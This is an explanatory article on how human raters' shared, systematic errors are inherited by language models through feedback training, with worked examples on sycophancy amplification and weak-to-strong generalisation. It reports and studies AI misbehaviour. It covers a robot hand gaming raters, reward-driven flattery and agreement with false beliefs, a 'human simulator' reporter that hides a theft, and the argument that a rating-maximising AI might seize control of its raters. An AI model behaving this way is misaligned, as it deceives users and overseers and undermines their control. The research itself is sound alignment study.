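# How human raters' systematic errors pass into trained models through feedback and task decomposition

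## What systematic rater error is and how human judgements train a model

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them partly on human judgement. A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. The developer then pays people to compare the model's answers, grade them or write better ones, and adjusts the model until it produces more of what those people approve of. These people are called annotators, labellers or raters. Their work is fast and repetitive, so they make mistakes, and the effect on the model depends a good deal on whether those mistakes have a pattern. Collecting more judgements averages out scattered mistakes, but it doesn't remove a mistake that nearly every rater makes on the same kind of question, because in the data that mistake looks the same as a correct answer.

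### Kinds of error

The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of a measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. It defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably, and this part is usually assumed to average out to zero. If you weigh yourself ten times on a scale that reads two kilos heavy, the average will still be two kilos too high, but you can subtract the two kilos if you know about them.

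Labelling works the same way. Suppose a shop pays people to sort customer reviews into praise and complaints. A rater who reads "lovely kettle, boils fast" and hits the wrong key has made a random error, and would probably get it right on another pass. A rater who doesn't recognise sarcasm makes a systematic error, filing "Wonderful, it broke on the first day" and every similar review under praise. If nobody on the team knows that "sick" can mean excellent, they will all file "these headphones are sick" under complaints. The systematic error is then shared, meaning that many raters make it on the same items. Non-compliance is a separate problem, in which a rater is told to go by the text but uses the star rating next to it because that is quicker.

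Raters can make systematic errors without sharing them. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) examined 15 trained raters who had scored news summaries for OpenAI, and found that some were consistently harsher than their colleagues and others consistently more lenient. These errors run in opposite directions, so they roughly cancel in a large pool that mixes both kinds of rater. Errors that raters share do not cancel. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from language models, in which annotators choosing text that satisfies certain constraints can drift together towards evasive answers with little content.

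Non-compliance is one cause of wrong labels, and the errors it produces can be random or systematic. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use the word "error" only for non-compliance, which they distinguish from ambiguous instructions, items that don't contain the answer and questions of personal opinion. The ten researchers they interviewed mostly described good-faith lapses, such as tiredness or judging a text's sentiment from keywords without reading it properly. Relying on keywords is both non-compliance and systematic error, and it is also shared error if all the raters pick the same keywords.

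Raters take shortcuts often enough that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preference data through a vendor, removed more than 350 annotators for repeatedly failing quality or performance checks. A newer shortcut is to have a chatbot do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admitted to using language models for open-ended questions. That figure concerns written answers, and raters who only click on the better of two responses may cheat less. When raters do rely on a chatbot, they repeat its mistakes instead of each making different ones.

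### Not knowing, being misled, not doing as told

A rater who marks a wrong answer as right may not know the subject. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Ignorance often produces systematic rather than random error, because people who don't know the answer tend to make the same plausible guess. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia was a large historic city and didn't know that the capital is Harrisburg. They were about as confident as the people who said no, so giving extra weight to confident votes did not correct the result.

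Other raters could have judged the content but respond to its presentation. In the experiments of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators' estimates of factual error depended strongly on how assertive an answer sounded, both when the experimenters set the tone through the prompt and when they used the annotators' own ratings of assertiveness. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that every group of judges favoured longer texts. The preference was weakest among experts and strongest in GPT-4, a language model doing the same job. GPT-4 even ranked answers with several minor factual errors above answers that were correct and short, so replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily avoid human bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity and confidence among the common sources of error in preference data.

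Some raters are instructed to reward the correct answer but reward the longer one because reading both takes too long. In the dataset, they are indistinguishable from raters who were misled by length, but the remedies differ. Retraining or attention checks may help with raters who are skipping the work. These measures do little for careful raters who sincerely find the fluent answer more convincing, for whom the textbook suggests fact-checking and expert labels.

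### Two pools of raters

Take two pools of raters answering yes-or-no questions, every one of them right 80% of the time. In the independent pool, each rater has a 20% chance of error on any question, regardless of what the others do. Put five of them on each question and take the majority. The verdict is wrong only if at least three err together, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

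So voting cuts the error from 20% to about 5.8%, and eleven raters would bring it down to about 1.2%. In the identical pool, all the raters are wrong on the same 20% of questions, so their vote is unanimous and the error stays at 20%, whether there are five raters or five thousand.

A manager who can't see the right answers might choose between the pools by checking how often raters agree. Two members of the independent pool agree on 68% of questions (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%), while two members of the identical pool agree on all of them, so the manager would pick the wrong pool. Harvey and colleagues found that annotation teams often rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, even though four of their ten interviewees conceded that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels.

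The arithmetic for the independent pool follows from a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why real voters rarely meet these conditions. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but they still share evidence, concepts and distractions, so their mistakes are correlated. People who are right about most things are also mostly wrong on some narrow types of question, such as when a lying witness seems honest. On those questions, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. If five independent raters each have a 40% chance of being right, their majority has only about a 32% chance. Prelec and colleagues found a similar effect when art professionals judged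 whether works were priced above or below $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the right range, and the panel's majority vote had a 10% chance.

Real preference data probably lie somewhere between the two pools. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that disagreement is mostly random error when the criteria are clear and raters hold settled views, as they plausibly do when one answer is obviously better. They found that this does not hold for value-laden questions, where filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing noise that averaged zero should not move averages that far. Some of the change could come from careless raters, since a person clicking at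 random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 50 and so raises the score of a harmless prompt, but then carelessness is also pushing ratings in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explores the possibility that working conditions also change a rater's judgement during the job. If a long shift tires all raters in the same way, the errors caused by fatigue are not random either.

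### How feedback training works

These judgements enter a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or feedback training for short. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) popularised the current method, in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour and the agent learned to produce the behaviour they preferred. Feedback training is now one of several stages in training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results. Feedback training handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so raters matter most where there is no answer key to reveal their errors.

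The procedure starts with comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one, many thousands of times over. The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, and fitting it means adjusting it until the numbers predict the raters' picks as closely as possible. The standard link between numbers and picks is

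P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. Two answers with equal scores split the raters evenly. As the gap widens, the better answer wins more often. The parameter β says how closely raters follow the scores: at zero they flip coins, and at very high values they almost never pick the lower-scoring answer. With β set to 1, a gap of about 1.39 means that 80% of raters choose the better answer.

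Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that fixing β at one value, as developers typically do, treats every departure from the true scores as random noise. The formula allows for mistakes, and for more of them when two answers are close in quality. But for any positive β, the predicted chance that a rater picks the worse answer never exceeds half. If most raters pick the worse answer, the only way to fit the data is to give that answer the higher score.

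Their example is the Linda problem, from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about a woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and say which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the answer with the fallacy. The reward model, with β at 1, scores it 1.39 points above the correct one. It would assign exactly the same gap if 80% of raters had preferred an answer that really was better. (Horter and colleagues' own remedy is to vary β from one comparison to the next.)

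The last step is to train the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the model that writes the answers. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. No rater has to look at each answer, so training follows whatever the reward model has learned from the raters, including any preference for confident prose, and the policy may end up favouring such prose more than the raters did. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. Hiring more raters would not have helped, since they all had the same view.

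### Amplification, distillation and debate

Some outputs are too long or too technical for a rater to judge. For these, researchers have proposed scalable oversight methods, which are meant to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably.

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, consulting copies of a model on each, and combining the answers. The person decides how to split and how to combine, and the copies learned from human answers to easier questions. Small failure rates add up across these steps. In an example from CeSIA's AI safety textbook, a model misbehaves 1% of the time, and a combination of ten decisions goes wrong 9.6% of the time if any one failure spoils the whole.

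Distillation trains a single, faster model to reproduce the amplified system's answers. The human judgements within that system affect its answers, and so also affect what the new model learns. The new model can then serve as the assistant in another round of amplification.

In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge, or a model standing in for one, decides who won. The argument narrows the dispute to points small enough for the judge to settle. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats the human as an oracle that answers questions at the ends of a branching argument. Repeating a question is enough if the oracle's errors are random, but if the oracle is systematically wrong about a question, the procedure needs a different one.

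A model may learn its raters' shared errors as if they were part of the task, and methods for extending human judgement to harder questions may extend those errors too. UK AISI's funding agenda treats systematic human error as an open research problem, and its *Cognitive Science* page lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that existing protocols such as debate may fail because they have no good way of aggregating correlated evidence. A pool of identical raters presents the same problem, since their judgements are correlated.

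Researchers have responded in four ways. Some expect a capable model to overcome its raters' errors because it has a great deal of other evidence about what is true. Others want to model the errors and correct for them. Supporters of amplification hope that asking smaller questions and collecting repeated answers will reduce the effect of mistakes. The UK AISI post on debate instead assumes that people are wrong on some small fraction of questions, without knowing which, and looks for an oversight procedure that stays safe despite those errors.

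## The view that models inherit their raters' errors

A model that learns from ratings scores best in training when it predicts the ratings, including the wrong ones. Suppose 80% of raters pick Philadelphia over Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the rater's pick. The penalty averages 0.50 for a reward model that gives Philadelphia an 80% chance of being picked, and 1.33 for one that gives Harrisburg an 80% chance because it is correct. Training lowers the penalty, so it pushes the reward model towards Philadelphia, even if the model's earlier training text contained the right answer many times.

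Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, gave this view its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Item 20 describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A learner gains nothing from random errors, because it can't use them to predict new ones. It does gain from learning a regular error, because one simple rule can predict many mistakes. For example, if raters pick the most famous city when asked for a capital, that rule predicts their mistakes about Pennsylvania, Australia, Turkey and Brazil. Yudkowsky concludes that the best predictive account of human answers has to include the errors. He regards this as a fact about the environment and not about any particular training method, which would mean that a better learning algorithm only learns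 the errors sooner.

Item 21 contrasts a model's beliefs with its goals. Training corrects false beliefs about the world because they make the model's predictions fail. But if the model has learned to satisfy mistaken raters, their ratings won't correct it because they contain the same mistake.

Yudkowsky holds that a system which perfectly learned what raters reward, and perfectly maximised it, would kill the raters. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, sets out the reasoning. Tyre asks why a reward model that is a little off should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that it wouldn't be if it were only a little off everywhere, but he expects ratings to be wildly wrong in some situations. In one of his everyday examples, queues take up 95% of a theme park visit but perhaps 30% of the memory, so visitors would overrate the day afterwards.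 Wherever high ratings and real benefit differ during training, a model that pursues high ratings earns more reward than one that pursues real benefit, so training strengthens the goal of getting high ratings. A powerful system with this goal might later secure its ratings by taking control of the raters, or of the software that records their votes.

Wentworth also points out that item 20 describes what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings, but leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system. The more modest claim, that models pick up their raters' predictable mistakes, doesn't require such a system and is easier to test.

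### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

In a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, Paul Christiano, later lead author of the 2017 paper that popularised feedback training, described two ways a system could fit the same labels. A system trained to label videos might learn to predict what label a person would give, by modelling the person. Or it might learn how videos relate to descriptions, much as people do, and model the videos directly. On an ordinary video of an apple, both give the same label. They can differ on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. A system that predicts labellers may label it "apple", since some labellers would take the money. Christiano expected a search for short programs to favour systems that predict people, and a search for small circuits, which limits computation, to favour systems that model the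 videos.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) developed the distinction in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action, so it has to keep track of what is happening in the room. The developers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to label. They hope to get a direct translator, which puts the system's internal picture of the room into human terms. They might instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. If someone steals the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

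If every training label is correct, both reporters give the same answers in training and receive the same penalty. But if one video in a thousand fools the labeller, the human simulator matches all thousand labels and the direct translator matches only 999, so the human simulator receives the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they thought developers had plausible ways to eliminate errors from a training set, and that a method which reliably found the direct translator from perfect labels would probably tolerate a few bad ones.

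Finding such a method is difficult even with perfect labels. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or more sensitive to the system's internal state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers vary with the internal state, but they still reflect only what a person could infer from the video. Counterexamples like this show that training could produce a human simulator. The researchers did not estimate how often it would, because they were looking for methods that work even in the worst case.

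### How a slight preference grows in training

The standard preference formula makes it possible to calculate how much of a rater's error reaches the finished model. Let r be an answer's real quality, and let raters add a bonus b to any answer that flatters the user. Write F = 1 for a flattering answer and F = 0 for a plain one. With β set to 1, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = logistic([r(A) + bF(A)] − [r(B) + bF(B)]).

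This is the original formula with r + bF in place of r, so the scores that best fit the raters' picks are r + bF, possibly with the same constant added to every score.

We can estimate b, the raters' bias toward flattering answers, from pairs of equal quality. If raters pick the flattering answer 55% of the time, then logistic(b) = 0.55, and b = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. Adding more raters doesn't reduce this bias. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error is about 0.20, as large as the bias, so the reward model might miss the bias or overstate it. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.02, and the reward model reproduces the bias closely.

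When the developer trains the policy on these scores, the penalty for straying from the starting model is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, the policy with the highest average score after this penalty is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp((r(y) + bF(y))/τ).

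When a flattering answer and a plain one are equally good, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the plain one by exp(b/τ). If flattering and plain answers have the same distribution of quality, the overall odds of a flattering answer rise by the same factor.

With τ = 0.1 that factor is exp(2.0), or about 7.4. A starting model that flatters 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. Training raises the odds to 7.4 to 9, which is a share of about 45%. The result depends heavily on τ:

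| τ | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering answers, from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

At τ = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds by 55/45, the ratio in the raters' choices. At τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by that ratio raised to the tenth power. A preference so slight that few raters would notice it in themselves can then determine almost half the answers.

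The calculation assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the answers are otherwise equal. Real training often stops short of the optimum, and flattering answers are often worse. If every plain answer were 0.3 points better, flattery would fall from 10% to about 4%. The developer might well be pleased with that, but with unbiased raters it would have fallen to about 0.5%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. By sycophancy they mean agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/τ) over agreeing answers, m₀ the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z the average over all answers. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

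p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

In the flattery example, if plain answers score 0, then p = 0.1, m₁ = 7.44, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.64. The formula gives a change of 0.35, so the share of answers that agree with the falsehood rises from 10% to 45%. The factor p(1 − p) makes the effect smaller when the starting model rarely agrees with the falsehood. If it agrees in one answer in a thousand, the same bias raises the rate only to about 0.7%.

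Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few very high-scoring answers can dominate them. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the most charming 5% score 0.8. Training at τ = 1 reduces agreement slightly, from 10% to 9.6%. Training at τ = 0.1 raises it to 86%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are then charming ones. A developer who tested the reward model under gentle training could therefore conclude that it discouraged sycophancy, and get the opposite result by training harder.

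Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging, over all pairs of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the average is positive, the learned reward favours agreement on average, provided the reward model can represent the preferences exactly. The average can be negative even when raters lean slightly towards agreement in most pairs, because strong, correct preferences in a few pairs can outweigh them. For example, if 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but 95% prefer the correction in the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ −0.11, and the reward favours correction on average.

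To see how often real reward models favour sycophantic answers, they took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or an "are you sure?" that challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Next, they had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others.

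This is good evidence that the reward shapes behaviour, but weaker evidence that the raters caused the lean towards agreement, since a reward model may also score the agreeing answer higher because it fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of preference data that did find that raters favour answers matching the user's views. They suggest that some raters may find agreement more supportive, and others may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, they expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

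They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which subtracts τ ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing answer. In the flattery example this is 0.20, the same as the bonus the raters added. To apply the correction, the developer must know to look for this bias and have a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same reasoning to raters under psychological strain, who might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of picking the validating answer by δ, the average chance across all judgements rises by fδ. If 20% of judgements come from strained raters and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives b ≈ 0.12. At τ = 0.1, the odds of a validating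 answer then rise 3.3-fold, so a model that gave such answers 10% of the time would give them 27% of the time.

Shared working conditions don't change the size of this shift, but they make it harder to detect. A thousand raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues' judgements, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. When 48 independent raters judge a single comparison, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points can't be reliably distinguished from sampling error. These values are illustrative. Public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is still unclear whether strain affects preference ratings at all.

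### The rule that raters follow

Preference data usually doesn't include the instructions a company gives its raters, so when raters follow a different rule, the reward model learns the raters' rule.

Suppose a company tells its raters to choose the correct answer. They do this on short factual questions, but on questions about long contracts, only 40% check the answers and pick the correct one. The other 60% pick the longer answer without checking. A tenant's lease forbids subletting, and the prompt asks whether the tenant may sublet. The correct answer is a single line that cites the clause, and the wrong answer is three paragraphs on why subletting is fine. The wrong answer gets 60% of the votes, so the reward model scores it 0.41 points higher, and at τ = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one by about 58. The damage is greatest when the correct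 answer is short, because where a long correct answer is available, both groups of raters will pick it and the policy can learn to write it.

An overall accuracy check would barely show the problem. Suppose contract questions make up 5% of the comparisons, and raters always pick the longer answer on them. If that answer is wrong half the time, only 2.5% of all labels are wrong. But those errors all fall on one kind of question. Because the reward model takes the prompt as an input, it can learn to reward length on contract questions and correctness everywhere else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluations that control for length, which would expose this shortcut, but a company has to suspect length before it runs one.

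### Whether the errors are easier to learn than the truth

These derivations describe a reward model with unlimited data and a policy trained to its optimum. Actual models learn from limited data, and the main objection to the inheritance view is that the truth may be easier to learn than the raters' errors. Tyre makes this argument in his dialogue with Wentworth. Early in training, a model has learned little about the rating process. When raters mark it down for plans that involve stabbing, shooting or freezing people, the easy lesson is that harming people is bad. The rule "avoid whatever the raters would notice and dislike" may fit the ratings slightly better, but a model has to learn much more about raters to apply it.

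Tyre admits that his hope requires the model to generalise by just the right amount. A model that generalises too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still stab them with birch-handled ones. If the model generalises too far, it learns a theory of the raters, and the simple lesson about harm no longer protects people.

Whether a model learns its raters' errors can depend on the size of the dataset. In the Pennsylvania example, the reward model that stayed accurate received an extra penalty of 0.83 per comparison. If 1% of comparisons are of this kind, a dataset of 1,000 contains ten of them, and learning the raters' mistake saves a total of 8.3, or about 12 bits of information. Suppose a learner adopts a more complicated rule only when the rule saves more bits than it takes to write down. At eight bits per character, 12 bits is enough for a character and a half.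 With a million comparisons, the saving is about 12,000 bits, enough for a 1,500-character description of the raters' habits. Neural networks don't literally count bits this way, but the arithmetic shows how a model could ignore an error in a small dataset and learn it from a large one.

Language models also know a lot before feedback training starts. A model that has already learned that Harrisburg is Pennsylvania's capital doesn't need ratings to teach it that, but it may need them to learn that its raters don't know it. This favours learning the truth over learning the raters' errors, but only partly, because the text the model learned from also contains many people's mistakes and many descriptions of those mistakes. A few examples may therefore be enough for the model to start predicting what raters get wrong. Researchers have begun to measure whether a model learns the truth or its labeller's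 errors, by training strong models on labels from weaker ones.

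## The view that capable models learn past their raters' errors

A model trained on millions of pages about chemistry needs raters' labels only to show it that the task is to give correct answers, and labels can do that even when many of them are wrong. Suppose raters mark chemical statements as true or false and get 80% of them right. If the model can already judge well which statements are true, its judgments will match about 80% of the labels. An unrelated property, such as whether the statement mentions a metal, will match about half. Fifty labels would nearly always be enough to tell the two apart.

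Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found signs of this when they fine-tuned language models on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Ten yes-or-no labels carry at most ten bits of information, too little to teach a model law or physics. The much smaller Llama-3 8B did not reliably show what it knew even after 1,024 correct labels. They call this only weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples, because OpenAI's earlier training may have made this test easy for GPT-4o-mini.

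If labels only identify the task, a model could do it better than the people who wrote the labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, a term from OpenAI's 2023 experiments in which a strong model (the student) learned from the labels of a weaker one (the teacher), which stood in for human raters.

### Why scattered errors do little harm

An older result from image classification shows how much random error a network can tolerate. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and for each correct label they added up to 100 random ones. Take the case of 20 random labels per correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so the right digit's share of all the labels is

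1/21 + (20/21) × (1/10) ≈ 14.3%,

and each wrong digit's share is about 9.5%. A network that predicts these labels as well as possible gives the right digit a probability of 14.3% and each of the others 9.5%. Its top guess is therefore correct, although six labels in seven are wrong. With 100 random labels per correct one, the margin shrinks to 10.9% against 9.9%, and the best network still got 91% of test images right.

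A network can also learn past errors that aren't spread evenly. When the experimenters skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, at 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was about as common as the right one. More noise requires more data, however. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

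Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved a general version in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If there are K categories and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, where each digit is equally likely to get any of the ten labels.

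Neither result covers systematic errors. Rolnick and colleagues let the noise depend on the correct digit "but not on the image itself", whereas a systematic error does depend on the image. Suppose one 7 in ten has a bar through the stem, and raters who have never seen a crossed 7 label all of these as 4. Labels for 7s are 90% correct overall, but the most common label for crossed 7s is wrong. The network can detect the bar, so it learns that a 7 with a bar is a 4. It can learn past its raters' errors only if the correct label is the most common one for every kind of input it can tell apart, and systematic errors violate that condition.

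A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning in which a program or another model checks the answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the idea that noise mainly slows learning as long as the reward stays informative. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disagrees, noting that real annotation errors are often systematic. A review of such experiments, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), partly reconciles the two views by arguing that systematic errors act much like noise if the model can't exploit them for reward. Using the model's own mistakes as reference answers lowered accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The small loss even with entirely wrong answers fits the view that training mostly draws out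 skills the model already has. But when a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

### When a student can't copy the mistake

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct errors that aren't random at all. Their teacher is a crude rule for film reviews, which labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". Here are four reviews that mean nearly the same thing:

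| Review | Label from the rule | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An incredible waste of two hours | positive | negative |
| A horrible waste of two hours | negative | negative |
| Two hours wasted on a horrible film | negative | negative |
| Horrible, and I want my two hours back | negative | negative |

Now suppose the student represents texts by their meaning, and so gives paraphrases the same answer. Its answers differ from one label if it calls all four reviews negative, and from three if it calls them all positive to match the label on the first. Training minimises disagreement with the labels, so the student learns to answer negative, which corrects the teacher's error. If the rule had mislabelled three of the four, training would have spread the error to the fourth.

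Lang and colleagues call the required property expansion. Here, a review's neighbours are its paraphrases. Expansion with constant c means that, for any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right, the share of mislabelled reviews with a neighbour in the group is more than c times the group's share of all correctly labelled reviews. If c is 0.85 and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, then more than 76% of the mislabelled ones have a neighbour that it gets right. A student that always classifies neighbours the same way gets those mislabelled reviews right too.

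They tested this on real film reviews, with a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers reflecting their meaning. Among negative reviews containing one of the two words, c was about 0.85. The rule mislabelled 11% of these and the student only 4%. Among positive reviews c was about 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the rule, with 35% errors against 33%. The student also learned to judge reviews containing neither word, which the rule had left unlabelled, with errors of 16% on negative ones and 29% on positive ones. (All the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.)

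Whether the student corrects the wrong labels depends on how it represents the text. A student that only counts words can match every label, including the wrong ones, by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else.

### What the student brings from its earlier training

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) works out when a student outperforms its teacher in models simple enough to analyse exactly. In one, both use ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalising large weights (a form of regularisation), so that the formula doesn't follow every accident of the sample. If the teacher's penalty was too small, its formula reflects some of those accidents, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth them away. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above the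 best value, this kind of student can never outperform it. Too large a penalty makes the teacher's formula too simple, and smoothing can't restore what was left out. Raters with a systematic blind spot seem closer to this oversimplified teacher than to the one that follows accidents of the sample.

A student with better features from pretraining may beat even a well-tuned teacher. Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes both vocabulary and reasoning. Vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the language, while reasoning is hard to learn but generally useful. A teacher that has learned only the vocabulary can pass it on to a student that can already reason. This is probably the most favourable comparison for human raters, who would supply the easy part (what people want from an answer) to a model that already has the hard part.

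A student can become accurate even when each of the teacher's labels is almost uninformative. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) study a teacher whose accuracy approaches that of a coin flip and a student that could copy it perfectly. They prove that there are two phases, one in which the student has too few weak labels and guesses at random, and one in which it has enough and becomes almost perfectly accurate. Pretraining has made the relevant feature stand out more for the student than for the teacher, so the faint signal in the labels adds up faster than the errors. But the proof also requires an upper limit on the number of weak labels, which Wu and Sahai believe is close to the point where the result stops holding. In a slightly richer model, they expect a third phase, "weak imitation", in which a student with enough labels learns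 to copy its teacher.

### When the raters' rule is itself simple

These results are less encouraging when raters follow a rule such as "prefer the longer answer". Because a language model can easily detect which of two answers is longer, it readily fits the raters' mistakes. Expansion doesn't help either, because it only works through neighbours that the student treats alike. A short answer and a padded version of it may mean the same thing, but a student that has learned to reward length will score them differently.

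How often raters use each rule determines whether correctness or length better predicts their labels. Suppose the correct answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs, and raters go by length on a random 30% of pairs and by correctness on the rest. Correctness then matches 91% of the labels and length matches 79%, so a student limited to one rule would learn correctness. If raters went by length on more than half the pairs, it would learn length. In practice a reward model can combine the rules, and with enough data it learns to give some weight to each, as it did with flattery.

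Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the same point about students that learn linearly from a fixed set of features. The student filters out the part of the teacher's error that its features can't represent and inherits the rest. In one pair of examples, both teachers have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. We can reproduce these figures by splitting the teacher's error into parts of 4 and 1 and assuming that the student's features would leave an error of 2 even with perfect labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the larger part. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, where the student filters out the teacher's random variation but can't overcome the teacher's blind spots.

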